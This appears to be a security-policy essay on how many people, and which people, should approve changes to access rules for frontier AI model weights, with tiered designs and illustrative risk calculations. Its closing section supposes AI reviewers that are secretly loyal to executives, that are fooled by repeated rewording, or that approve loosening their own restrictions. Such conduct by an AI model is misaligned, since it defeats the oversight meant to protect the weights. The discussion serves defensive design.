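RAND lists multiparty authorization at SL3 as one example of how to control sensitive interactions with the weights, so the approval it describes is for access, not for changes to the access rules. Despite its name, RAND's attack category "Undermining the Access Control System Itself" doesn't cover dishonest rule changes either. Its four methods involve flaws in encryption or sign-in, deliberate backdoors, bugs in the code, and theft of secrets that the system relies on. An administrator who quietly lowers a quorum needs none of these, because the software is working as designed.

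The attack methods on RAND's list that come closest to changing an access rule are in other categories, such as incorrect configuration, escalating one's own permissions, and bribery or extortion of staff. A security team could work through all 38 methods without asking who approves changes to access rules.

RAND's other measures are relevant to rule changes, though most don't require extra approvers. At SL3, a company should frequently compare its systems with an approved baseline, enforce security policies through code, and have two independent layers of security. RAND regards cutting the number of people with authorized access to the weights as critical. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for monitoring logs so that an administrator can't simply switch them off. Supporters of the one-level position could fairly cite these measures.

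SL3 and ASL-3 have similar names but treat insiders differently. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees and does not exclude those who can ask for the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

In an undated talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who directs a task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no public statement confirms this. If she was right, many developers were only just reaching the level at which RAND introduces multiparty authorization, and would need to put that in place before considering a third approver for rule changes.

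### A draft standard for the highest level

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, aims to let US developers activate SL5, the highest security level, within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a preliminary version of the requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole draft.

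The draft, which adds requirements to NIST's catalogue, includes AC-3(2), the dual-authorization control that NIST leaves out of its own baselines. Each developer chooses which commands need two people's approval, with emphasis on operations involving its most capable models or the encryption keys that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five levels by how thoroughly the company vets and monitors them, and require at least one person from the top level, a "custodian", to take part in any dual authorization for operations on model weights. They add this requirement partly because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

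They do not include CM-5(4), NIST's control requiring two people for system changes, or AU-9(5), which requires two people to delete or move logs. Their only configuration-management control governs which software may run near the weights. These omissions are weak evidence about rule changes, because the draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to need most existing high-security controls as well. A developer can increase the number of required approvers in an afternoon, so the first draft did not need to include that change. The developer could also put rule changes on its own list of commands for AC-3(2).

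The custodian requirement shows why comparing the number of approvers isn't enough. Suppose our company requires a custodian for every read of the weights but lets any two administrators edit the list of custodians. Two administrators without the top level of vetting could add one of themselves to the list and then approve a read, even though A and C are both 2. If a developer requires a particular kind of person to approve access, it needs the same kind of person, as well as the same number of people, to approve any change to the rule.

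Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out. If an administrator loosened an access rule at midnight, very little of the file could be gone by the time a colleague read the log the next morning. Anthropic had preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. A cap makes detection much more useful for protecting weights, provided that nobody can raise it through software. If it is a software setting, it needs as much protection as the quorum. A cap also doesn't stop somebody from using the model inside the company.

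### When a third person is worth adding

In the earlier made-up figures, requiring a third person for rule changes added little protection, because an insider with one willing approver could request access to the weights and copy them.

That changes if approved access does not let a researcher copy the file. At SL3, RAND recommends that authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. Suppose an approved researcher can run tests on the model, and an attempt to copy the weights through the testing software succeeds one time in ten. The risk through ordinary access falls from 1.1% to about 0.1%. The risk through rule changes is still about 0.4% when two administrators must agree, and about 0.01% when three must. Adding the third administrator now cuts the total risk from roughly 0.5% to 0.1%.

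The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. As a developer makes ordinary use of the weights safer, changing the rules becomes the easier way to steal them, and the case for setting C above A gets stronger. A developer whose researchers can download the weights with one colleague's approval should fix that before it adds a third approver for rule changes.

### A design in four tiers

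Suppose our company has made that fix and each month receives 200 requests to change access rules and 400 requests to read weights. It could sort them by what they put at risk. The volumes and waiting times in the table are illustrative, and the number of people includes the requester.

| What the request concerns | People needed | Target wait | Emergency route | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
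| Rules about approval, approvers and logging | Three, one from outside the administrators' department | One working day, then 24 hours before the change takes effect | Two people with the emergency account can restore the last approved settings | 2 |
| Rules that open weights, or models without safeguards | Three, one of them a custodian | 30 minutes, day or night | Anyone on call can close access; two people with the emergency account can open it for four hours | 8 |
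| Team-level rules | Two | Two working hours | One on-call engineer, if the rule does not affect weights, with review the next morning | 190 |
| Ordinary access to weights | Two, one of them a custodian | 15 minutes | Two people with the emergency account | 400 |

The rules about approval include the quorum, the list of six approvers, the log settings, any exceptions and the organization-level guardrail. They also include the file that sorts edits into tiers, because an administrator who could edit that file without anyone else's approval could reclassify a dangerous change as a routine one. Changes to these rules take effect after 24 hours, a delay that stops hardly anybody's work. During that time, the software notifies all the approvers, and any one of them can block the change until the group has discussed it.

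A change to the list of approvers needs three people even when it removes somebody, because an administrator with one accomplice on the list could otherwise remove the other five so that every request goes to the accomplice. If an approver's account is stolen, the company can suspend the account at once and edit the list later.

The rules that control access to model weights include the protected list, the sharing settings on the storage location and the roles that may read it. They also cover internal versions of a model that lack the filters outside customers get. Waiting for approval to change these rules can delay a training run or safety test, so a small group of approvers takes turns being on call. Night cover for eight requests a month is expensive unless the company adds it to the duties of a security team already on call.

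Team-level rules decide, for example, who may edit a project's code or join its mailing list. Adding one named researcher to the model-testing group for thirty days is also a team-level change, but adding a whole department, or anyone without an end date, counts as opening access to the weights.

Software can do most of the sorting. Before each edit, it lists who can reach the weights or ask for them now, and who could do so after the edit. If the edit would expand that list by anything more than one named person with an end date, it needs three people. It also needs three if the software can't work out the list, as with deeply nested groups. This default is safe but can add work for the on-call approvers, who would get 27 requests a month instead of eight if the software couldn't trace 10% of the 190 team-level edits. Banning nested groups from anything connected to the weights avoids this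 and makes the rules easier to read.

This design protects weights better than research secrets. According to a later RAND report on algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build better models, these insights exist in code, documents and conversations, and are hard to keep in one place. Hundreds of team-level rules therefore protect them, and requiring a third person for changes to all of those rules would raise the bar for nearly every change. A developer that worries more about its methods than its weights could pick out the few repositories with the most valuable code and treat their rules like the rules on weights. That worry is reasonable, since Linwei Ding took documents from Google.

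### How each position would move the lines

Supporters of a higher bar on every change would require three people to approve the 190 team-level edits too. At ten minutes per edit, this would add about 32 hours of approvers' time a month and delay the edits, but the company would no longer depend on software to sort them correctly. This may be the right choice for a developer that has just found it does not know who has privileged access. It could require three approvers for every change for a few months while it cleans up its groups, then relax the requirement for team-level rules.

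Supporters of the one-level position would reduce the number of people required for the ten most dangerous changes each month from three to two. The company would save under two hours of approvers' time a month, plus some waiting. They would not reduce any requirement to one person, and they could keep the 24-hour delay and the notices, since neither needs another approver. They would also have to keep the custodian for changes to the rules on weights, because ordinary access to weights requires one.

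The case against requiring three approvers for access-rule changes is strongest at a small developer. If only six engineers can understand the company's access rules, it may be unable to find three independent approvers at 2 a.m., and staff would soon be using the emergency account for ordinary work. Requiring two approvers, a delay and an automatic check would probably protect the company better.

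The table follows the short-list position. People who agree on a short list can still disagree about what belongs on it, particularly whether to include access to models without safeguards. Safety researchers use such models every day, and a company where dozens of teams do so might get far more than eight requests a month. The company could put access to the most capable unreleased model on the list and leave out older ones. But an older model may still be dangerous, so the choice should depend on what the model can do, not its age.

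For a large developer that has made its weights hard to copy, it seems worth requiring a third person for the ten dangerous changes. Dropping this requirement would save very little, and an insider has more to gain from changing the rules than from asking for access. The evidence for requiring a third person is weaker than the evidence for requiring independent approvers, so a developer that can manage only one should choose independence.

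### A new training cluster

When a developer brings a new computer cluster into use, its administrators may make more access-rule changes in two weeks than they usually make in a month. Suppose they make 300, of which 60 set up the storage and program accounts that will handle model weights. If two approvers each spend ten minutes on every one of the 60, they will need 20 hours between them, and by the end they will probably be approving changes without reading them.

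The company could write the 60 settings as a template in code. Two approvers, one of them a custodian, would spend three hours each checking the template, and software would then apply it and block any setting that differs. Checking would take six hours in total instead of 20, and the approvers would see how the settings fit together. But an error in the template affects every machine that uses it, so the company should also have somebody try to break into a test cluster before it applies the template widely. Building a cluster takes months, so a few days of testing will rarely delay the work.

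While the cluster is empty, its settings can count as team-level rules, so engineers can change them quickly. The stricter bar has to apply before the cluster holds any weights. This is easy to get wrong because the weights may not be copied in. A training run creates them on the cluster and saves them at intervals, so the three-person check must come before the run starts. After that, any change to the storage or the program accounts needs three people.

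### An urgent outage

Suppose a training run stops at 2 a.m. because an access-rule edit that afternoon accidentally removed its permission to read its saved weights, and the idle cluster costs $20,000 an hour. Waiting half an hour for on-call approvers costs $10,000, while waiting six hours for the office to open costs $120,000. The $110,000 difference can pay for a lot of on-call cover at night.

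The on-call engineer's quickest fix is to undo the afternoon's edit. One person should not be able to do this alone, even though three people approved the earlier version, because the edit may have tightened access for a good reason. For example, if it removed an employee under investigation, undoing it would let that person back in. The software should therefore compare the two versions. If restoring the earlier version would give only the stalled program more access than it has now, the engineer and one approver can restore it together. Otherwise the engineer needs the usual three people, and the on-call approvers can restore only the program's permission.

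In a worse outage, the approval system itself fails and nobody can approve anything. Two people with the emergency account can then give the training program access for four hours while others repair the system. They should not lower the quorum to zero until morning, even though that would solve the problem at once. That edit would open the weights to everybody in the eligible group, and a tired engineer could easily forget to reverse it. A dishonest administrator would also want to make that edit during an outage, perhaps one he had caused.

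### A contractor group

A developer may want fifteen people from an outside firm to test an unreleased model without its safeguards for six weeks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, deals with this kind of work. Its first recommendation is that security concerns should not stand in the way of safety. An approval process that takes longer than the testing would go against that recommendation.

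Creating the group gives outsiders access to a model without safeguards, so it needs approval from three people, one of them a custodian. They approve a group of no more than fifteen named people that closes after six weeks. If a tester then falls ill, one colleague can approve a replacement within two hours, because the change stays within limits that three people have already agreed. Raising the fifteen-person limit, extending the six weeks or giving the group access to another model needs approval from three people again.

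The developer also has to know who can change the accounts. If the testers sign in through their own firm's staff directory, an administrator there could give one of the fifteen accounts to someone the developer doesn't know, and the name in the developer's logs would stay the same. Creating the accounts in the developer's own directory and giving each tester a hardware key is safer. If that is impractical, connecting the outside directory should count as a rule about approval, with the one-day wait, because it gives another company part of the developer's access control.

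Contractors who run systems, as Edward Snowden did, need stricter limits than contractors who test models. Thiergart and colleagues would assign a vetting level to outside developers' staff, and would have a top-level employee escort any vendor who enters the most secure areas without the highest clearance. A developer could let contractors propose changes to its access rules but require every approver to be an employee. It should count two contractors from the same firm as one person, because the firm's managers may be able to direct both.

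## Who should hold the approval power

For the most sensitive changes, the four-tier design requires an approver from outside the administrators' department. That person could work in the next office or for another organization, and the choice determines which insiders the stricter approval requirement can stop.

Suppose an administrator at our company proposes an exception that lets a new backup program read the weights without a colleague's approval. An approver needs to know what the exception does, including who controls the program's account, and whether the company needs it. The approver must also answer before the delay does harm, have no stake in the outcome, and be able to refuse without risking their job. The table compares nine possible holders of the approval power, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of that company's directors. The entries are judgments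 about a typical large developer, since nobody seems to have measured how well each holder meets these requirements.

| Holder | Knowledge of the change | Likely speed | Independence | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that owns the weights | Whether the work needs it | Minutes | Low | Its own deadlines and manager |
| Security team | What the edit opens up | Minutes, if on call | Moderate | Executives |
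| Both teams jointly | Both | The slower team's time | Good, below executive level | Executives |
| Executives | Little detail | Hours | Low when they want the change | Investors and competitors |
| Board committee | Little detail | Days | Good if the chief executive is not on it | Founders and shareholders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Little detail | Days | Good | Shareholders, if they can dissolve it |
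| Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | Good on the technology, partial on the need | Hours | Depends on who pays | Losing the contract |
| Cloud provider | The software but not the need | Hours | Good | A very large customer |
| Government | Varies | Days or weeks | High | Politicians |

### Approvers inside the company

The team that owns the weights can tell immediately whether it asked for a backup program. But it is better at judging whether a change is useful than whether the person requesting it is honest. Its members often share a manager and a deadline with that person, and they may find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

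The security team can trace which files the program could read and who could sign in as it. The team can't easily tell whether anyone needs the program, so it will tend to accept a plausible reason. At companies where the security team also runs the access system, the approver would be the administrator's own colleague.

Requiring approval from one person on each team brings both kinds of knowledge to the decision, and a malicious administrator would need accomplices on both teams. Approval takes as long as the slower team takes to respond. For the ten or so dangerous changes a month in the four-tier design, this seems the best arrangement a company can make with its own staff.

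Executives are accountable if the weights leak, but they are poor approvers of individual rule changes. They will usually rely on a summary from the administrator's department, and few engineers will vote against a change that the chief technology officer has already approved. Hiding each vote until the quorum is complete would reduce this deference a little. Executives are more useful for deciding which rules belong on the short list and for reading reports on how approvals are going. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included a similar body, an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programs.

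Some rule changes come from senior management. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it might turn off its ASL-3 measures, which include two-party control, if it found that a model did not need them. Its current policy is to keep or strengthen those protections. Ending an approval requirement for a whole model is a larger access-rule change than any an administrator would propose, and the approvers would probably receive it as an instruction from senior management.

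### Availability and capture

A group of approvers can fail because too few of them answer or too many are compromised. Suppose, using invented figures, that each approver is reachable with probability 0.7 when a request arrives and compromised with probability 0.02, independently of the others.

If three of six people must approve, a request can go ahead when at least three of them are reachable. The chances that exactly three, four, five or six are reachable are about 18.5%, 32.4%, 30.3% and 11.8%, so the group is available about 93% of the time. An attacker controls the quorum when at least three of the six are compromised. There are 20 ways to choose three people from six, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 20 × 0.02³ × 0.98³, or about 0.015%. The cases with more than three add almost nothing to this.

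A 2-of-3 group is available 78% of the time, and its chance of capture is 0.12%. The 3-of-6 group is better on both counts, but it requires finding and vetting three more people. Adding people reduces the chance of capture only if the quorum rises too. A 2-of-6 group is available 99% of the time, but its chance of capture is 0.57%, nearly five times that of the 2-of-3 group.

The assumption of independence matters more than either number. If all six approvers report to one manager, who is also compromised with probability 0.02 and can make them approve anything, the chance of capture rises to about 2.0%. That is more than 130 times the earlier figure, and moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-6 barely changes it. The quorum still protects against individual compromised approvers, but corrupting the manager is now the easiest way to capture it.

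This is a problem even if the approvers are less obedient. If each gives in to the manager half the time, at least three of six will do so 66% of the time, and the chance of capture is about 1.3%. The chance is slightly lower for a 2-of-3 group, about 1.1%, because the manager has fewer people to try.

A company can fix much of this without asking for more approvals. For example, it could require approval from two of five people in the manager's department and from one of three people whom the manager cannot reward or punish and who have no boss in common.

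| Group | Available | Captured, if everyone is independent | Captured, if one manager controls the inside approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3, all inside | 78% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 3 of 6, all inside | 93% | 0.015% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 5 inside and 1 of 3 outside | 94% | 0.02% | 0.14% |

The mixed group requires three approvals, like the 3-of-6 group, and is available about as often. If a manager is corrupt, the mixed group's risk of capture is about one-fourteenth that of the 3-of-6 group.

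The availability estimate has the same weakness as the capture estimate. If all six approvers live in one city, none may be available at 3 a.m., so the 93% holds only if some are on call or in other time zones.

An "outside" approver here is someone the manager doesn't control, who may still work at the company. An approver from another department is enough to guard against a department head. But both departments eventually report to the chief executive, so guarding against the chief executive requires an approver the chief executive doesn't control.

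### The case for approvers whom executives cannot command

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, that developers should guard against their own leaders. They worry that one person with sole control of AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy might seize a country without needing soldiers or officials to cooperate. They are most concerned about leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

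Forethought regards senior executives as the most significant security threat inside a developer, because they may already hold powerful permissions or be able to demand them. An executive could request unmonitored use of a model without safeguards, citing productivity or legal liability, or have the company's AI systems train later models to be secretly loyal to him or her. Forethought stresses that these risks depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025.

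Several of its remedies directly concern access:

- Developers could allow the use of models without safeguards only through software that logs and monitors it, or require several people's permission.
- They should control who can tamper with the weights, and store a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places so that people can check for changes.
- Different teams should run different stages of development, and more than one person should review the code.

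Its governance remedies include strong, independent boards, auditors with deep access, and contracts that let governments veto particularly dangerous projects. It does not specify who should approve a change to an access rule, but the answer is a short inference. If a chief executive can order staff to drop the requirement for several people's permission, the requirement does not bind the chief executive. In the terms used earlier, C is 1 for that person, whatever the software requires. In that case, someone outside the chief executive's command has to hold part of the approval power.

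Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that some can't be removed without another party's consent, and that a safeguard is harder to justify removing if it takes little of researchers' time. It also expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. This last argument fits access rules well, because an approval requirement that an executive could defeat over several months by replacing people one at a time might still stop an executive who is suddenly tempted.

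Davidson went further on the podcast AXRP, saying that in practice there are not many effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. He also said that the team that shapes a model's behavior could plant a secret loyalty without an executive's involvement, and that if it can read the alignment team's testing code, it can train the model to pass the tests. Keeping those teams from reading each other's code requires an access rule, so an edit that removes this restriction belongs on the short list even though it exposes no weights.

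He also pointed out that most security work aims to stop people copying weights, whereas planting a loyalty in a model requires permission to edit them. A cap on how fast data can leave the building does not prevent such edits. A developer that protects only the rules on who may read weights should also protect the rules on who may edit them.

The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number very made up. A developer may still have more ordinary reasons to want approvers the chief executive cannot control. An executive might want to skip a safety check before a launch, or a thief might take over the executive's account.

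Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) recommends that the industry restrict the ability of all employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around rules on internal use of AI. The recommendation applies once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### Objections to outside approvers

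An outsider will know less than the staff about what an edit does. A company director can't be expected to trace nested groups, and may approve whatever the security team recommends. This objection is strong for technical edits but weaker for the changes that worry Forethought. A director can understand a request to let the chief executive's office use the unreleased model without filters or logging. The company's software would have to translate edits into plain descriptions like that, and somebody other than the requester would have to control the translation.

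Outsiders are also slow to respond. If each of the three outsiders in the mixed group is reachable with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, the group is available 64% of the time instead of 94%. That would be too low when a training run is stalled. It matters much less for the two changes a month to the rules about approval, which already wait 24 hours before taking effect. Staff on call should keep the power to open a storage location in an emergency.

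Each outside approver is another person who could leak which unreleased models exist, and perhaps where the company keeps them. Code names and a plain list of who gains access would hide most of this, but would also make requests harder to judge. Three outsiders add little risk at a company where twenty researchers can already ask for the weights. An official or auditor who sees the same information from several competing developers is a bigger concern.

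The most serious objection to outside approvers is that they could become a second center of power. Forethought raises a similar concern about one of its own ideas, a committee that would interpret the rules AI systems follow. It warns that the committee could stage a coup if powerful systems deferred to it completely. A government that could open access to a developer's models would have some of the same power, and Forethought worries about coups by heads of state as well as by executives.

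The mixed group limits this danger, because outsiders cannot change any rule without two people inside the company. However, an outsider could still block a needed change until the company gave way on something else. To reduce that risk, the company could let staff tighten access without the outsiders and send any refusal to the full board after three days. But sending refusals to the board would weaken the check if the chief executive dominates it. A developer has to decide whether it is more worried about outsiders blocking needed changes or about a chief executive getting around them, and the answer may change as its models become more capable.

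A less strict arrangement gives outsiders no vote but notifies them of each approved change during the 24-hour delay. Any of them can then hold the change for two more days while the board reviews it. If no one does, the change goes ahead, so an outsider who is on holiday doesn't delay it. A dishonest executive could time a change for that holiday, but the outsider would see the notice on returning. This seems a sensible first step for a developer that has never given outsiders any say in its security.

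An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company but for another organization, knows enough to question a rule change and can answer within hours, but the company usually decides whether the evaluator may stay. A cloud provider could enforce an instruction without judging whether the change is wise. For example, it could refuse to switch off the approval system until it has phoned a named director. AWS already does something similar when it decides whether a locked-out approval team can recover. But many cloud providers also build AI models that compete with their customers', so a developer might not want its provider to see its rule changes.

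Anthropic's standards for people who review its risk reports could be used to test whether an approver is independent. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals involved, and everyone above them in their organization, must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Few of a developer's directors would meet these standards, because directors often hold shares.

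### What Anthropic's Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to passing. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined it, and said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026). An economist and an astrophysicist can ask good questions, but they would need technical help to assess an access-rule change.

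The Trust's main power is to elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorized seats. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes this structure, drawing on the filing Anthropic made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepares to sell shares to the public. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which exclude the election of the Trust's directors.

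The right to fill most of a board's seats does not guarantee a majority of its sitting directors, because seats can be vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reported in early October that the Trust elects four of seven directors but that one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive breaks ties. If such a board split evenly on whether to restrict the chief executive's own access, the chief executive would decide.

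According to loops, the agreement that governs the Trust is not public and presumably allows some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people it takes to change the rules of the Trust, which might itself guard the access rules. Kahn reports that the planned share sale will put more pressure on the structure.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Trust. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Since version 3.2, in April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval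 of the reviewers.

None of these powers covers access rules directly. Anthropic promises to follow the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later one. If a report said that changes to the rules on access to weights need three people's approval, and Anthropic later cut that to two, the Trust should learn of the change and could ask for a review. But the reports come out every three to six months, so the review could come months after a thief had copied the weights.

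The policy sets a higher bar for changing its rules than for applying them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer apply the policy, but changes need a proposal from both and the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic could copy that pattern for the few access rules that bind its executives by notifying a board committee or the Trust of each change. The Trust could object publicly in the closing commentary it contributes to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish annually.

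### Evaluator pledges, the White House accord and state laws

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accept embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. ANI reported both in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators working inside a developer would be well placed to read its log of rule changes, but the developer would have to grant them access to the log and a vote on the changes. A company negotiating the evaluators' terms could easily add notice of rule changes and the power to put a change on hold.

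Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which are three of the pieces a developer would need. Approval of access-rule changes is an internal control, so an auditor could reasonably test it, though this is an inference from the accord's general terms. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor who samples last quarter's changes can find out whether three people approved each one, but cannot block a change before it takes effect.

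State law regulates access rules only loosely. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, but it lets them choose the approvers. A developer that published a three-person requirement would, however, have a legal reason to follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

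For now, then, a developer that wants outsiders to approve access-rule changes has to arrange it by contract or in its own governance documents.

### Whether an AI reviewer counts as an approver

Software can read every edit within seconds without tiring. An AI reviewer could follow nested groups, compare the stated reason with the project's records, and write the plain-language summary that a director needs. Counting an AI system toward the quorum, as Google Cloud allows, would add a third approval with little extra effort.

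Pairing a human reviewer with an AI reviewer could work well against mistakes. Suppose an attentive human catches 60% of bad edits, as assumed earlier, and an AI catches 90%. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the pair catches 96%, compared with 84% for two people.

A dishonest administrator is a harder case, because he or she may have access to the same model and could privately try different wordings until one passes. The AI reviewer would then catch almost nothing, and protection would fall to the one human approver's 60%, which is less than two people would give. Human approvers do not allow unlimited attempts, and some would report the first one.

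An administrator who can edit the AI reviewer's instructions or swap the model behind it controls its vote, just as directory administrators on Amazon's cloud could once vote in an approver's name. Changes to the reviewer would therefore need approval from the same three people as changes to the quorum. Even then, the model could be secretly loyal to the executives, a risk Forethought has raised, because the people who train it may be the executives' closest subordinates.

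An AI reviewer may have its own interest in the outcome. Some access rules limit what the company's AI systems can reach, and a model that had drifted from its developers' intentions could approve an edit that loosened those limits. Anthropic names restrictions and code review among the likely safeguards against sabotage by AI. It also warns that AI-produced evidence about the safety of advanced systems may be suspect. Letting a model approve changes to its own restrictions conflicts with both points.

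A model from another company would be more independent. Davidson suggested on AXRP that two developers' systems could audit each other for secret loyalties, because the companies train them separately. For access rules, the other company's model would need to see the proposed edits, so a developer would have to run that model on its own machines or let a competitor's software read its security settings.

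The safest way to use an AI reviewer is to let it refuse or refer a change but not approve one. If it objects, an additional person has to review the change; otherwise, the number of people required stays the same. If a company makes 200 changes a month and the AI wrongly objects to 5% of them, approvers would get about ten extra requests. For team-level rules that cannot expose weights, a company might reasonably let the AI reviewer replace the second person, much as Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code.

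The company can test an AI reviewer more heavily than a human one, by sending it hundreds of deliberately bad edits every night and counting how many it misses, without trying anyone's patience. The company should write some of these tests itself and have an outside team write others, because a dishonest administrator would look for the cases the company had not thought to try.
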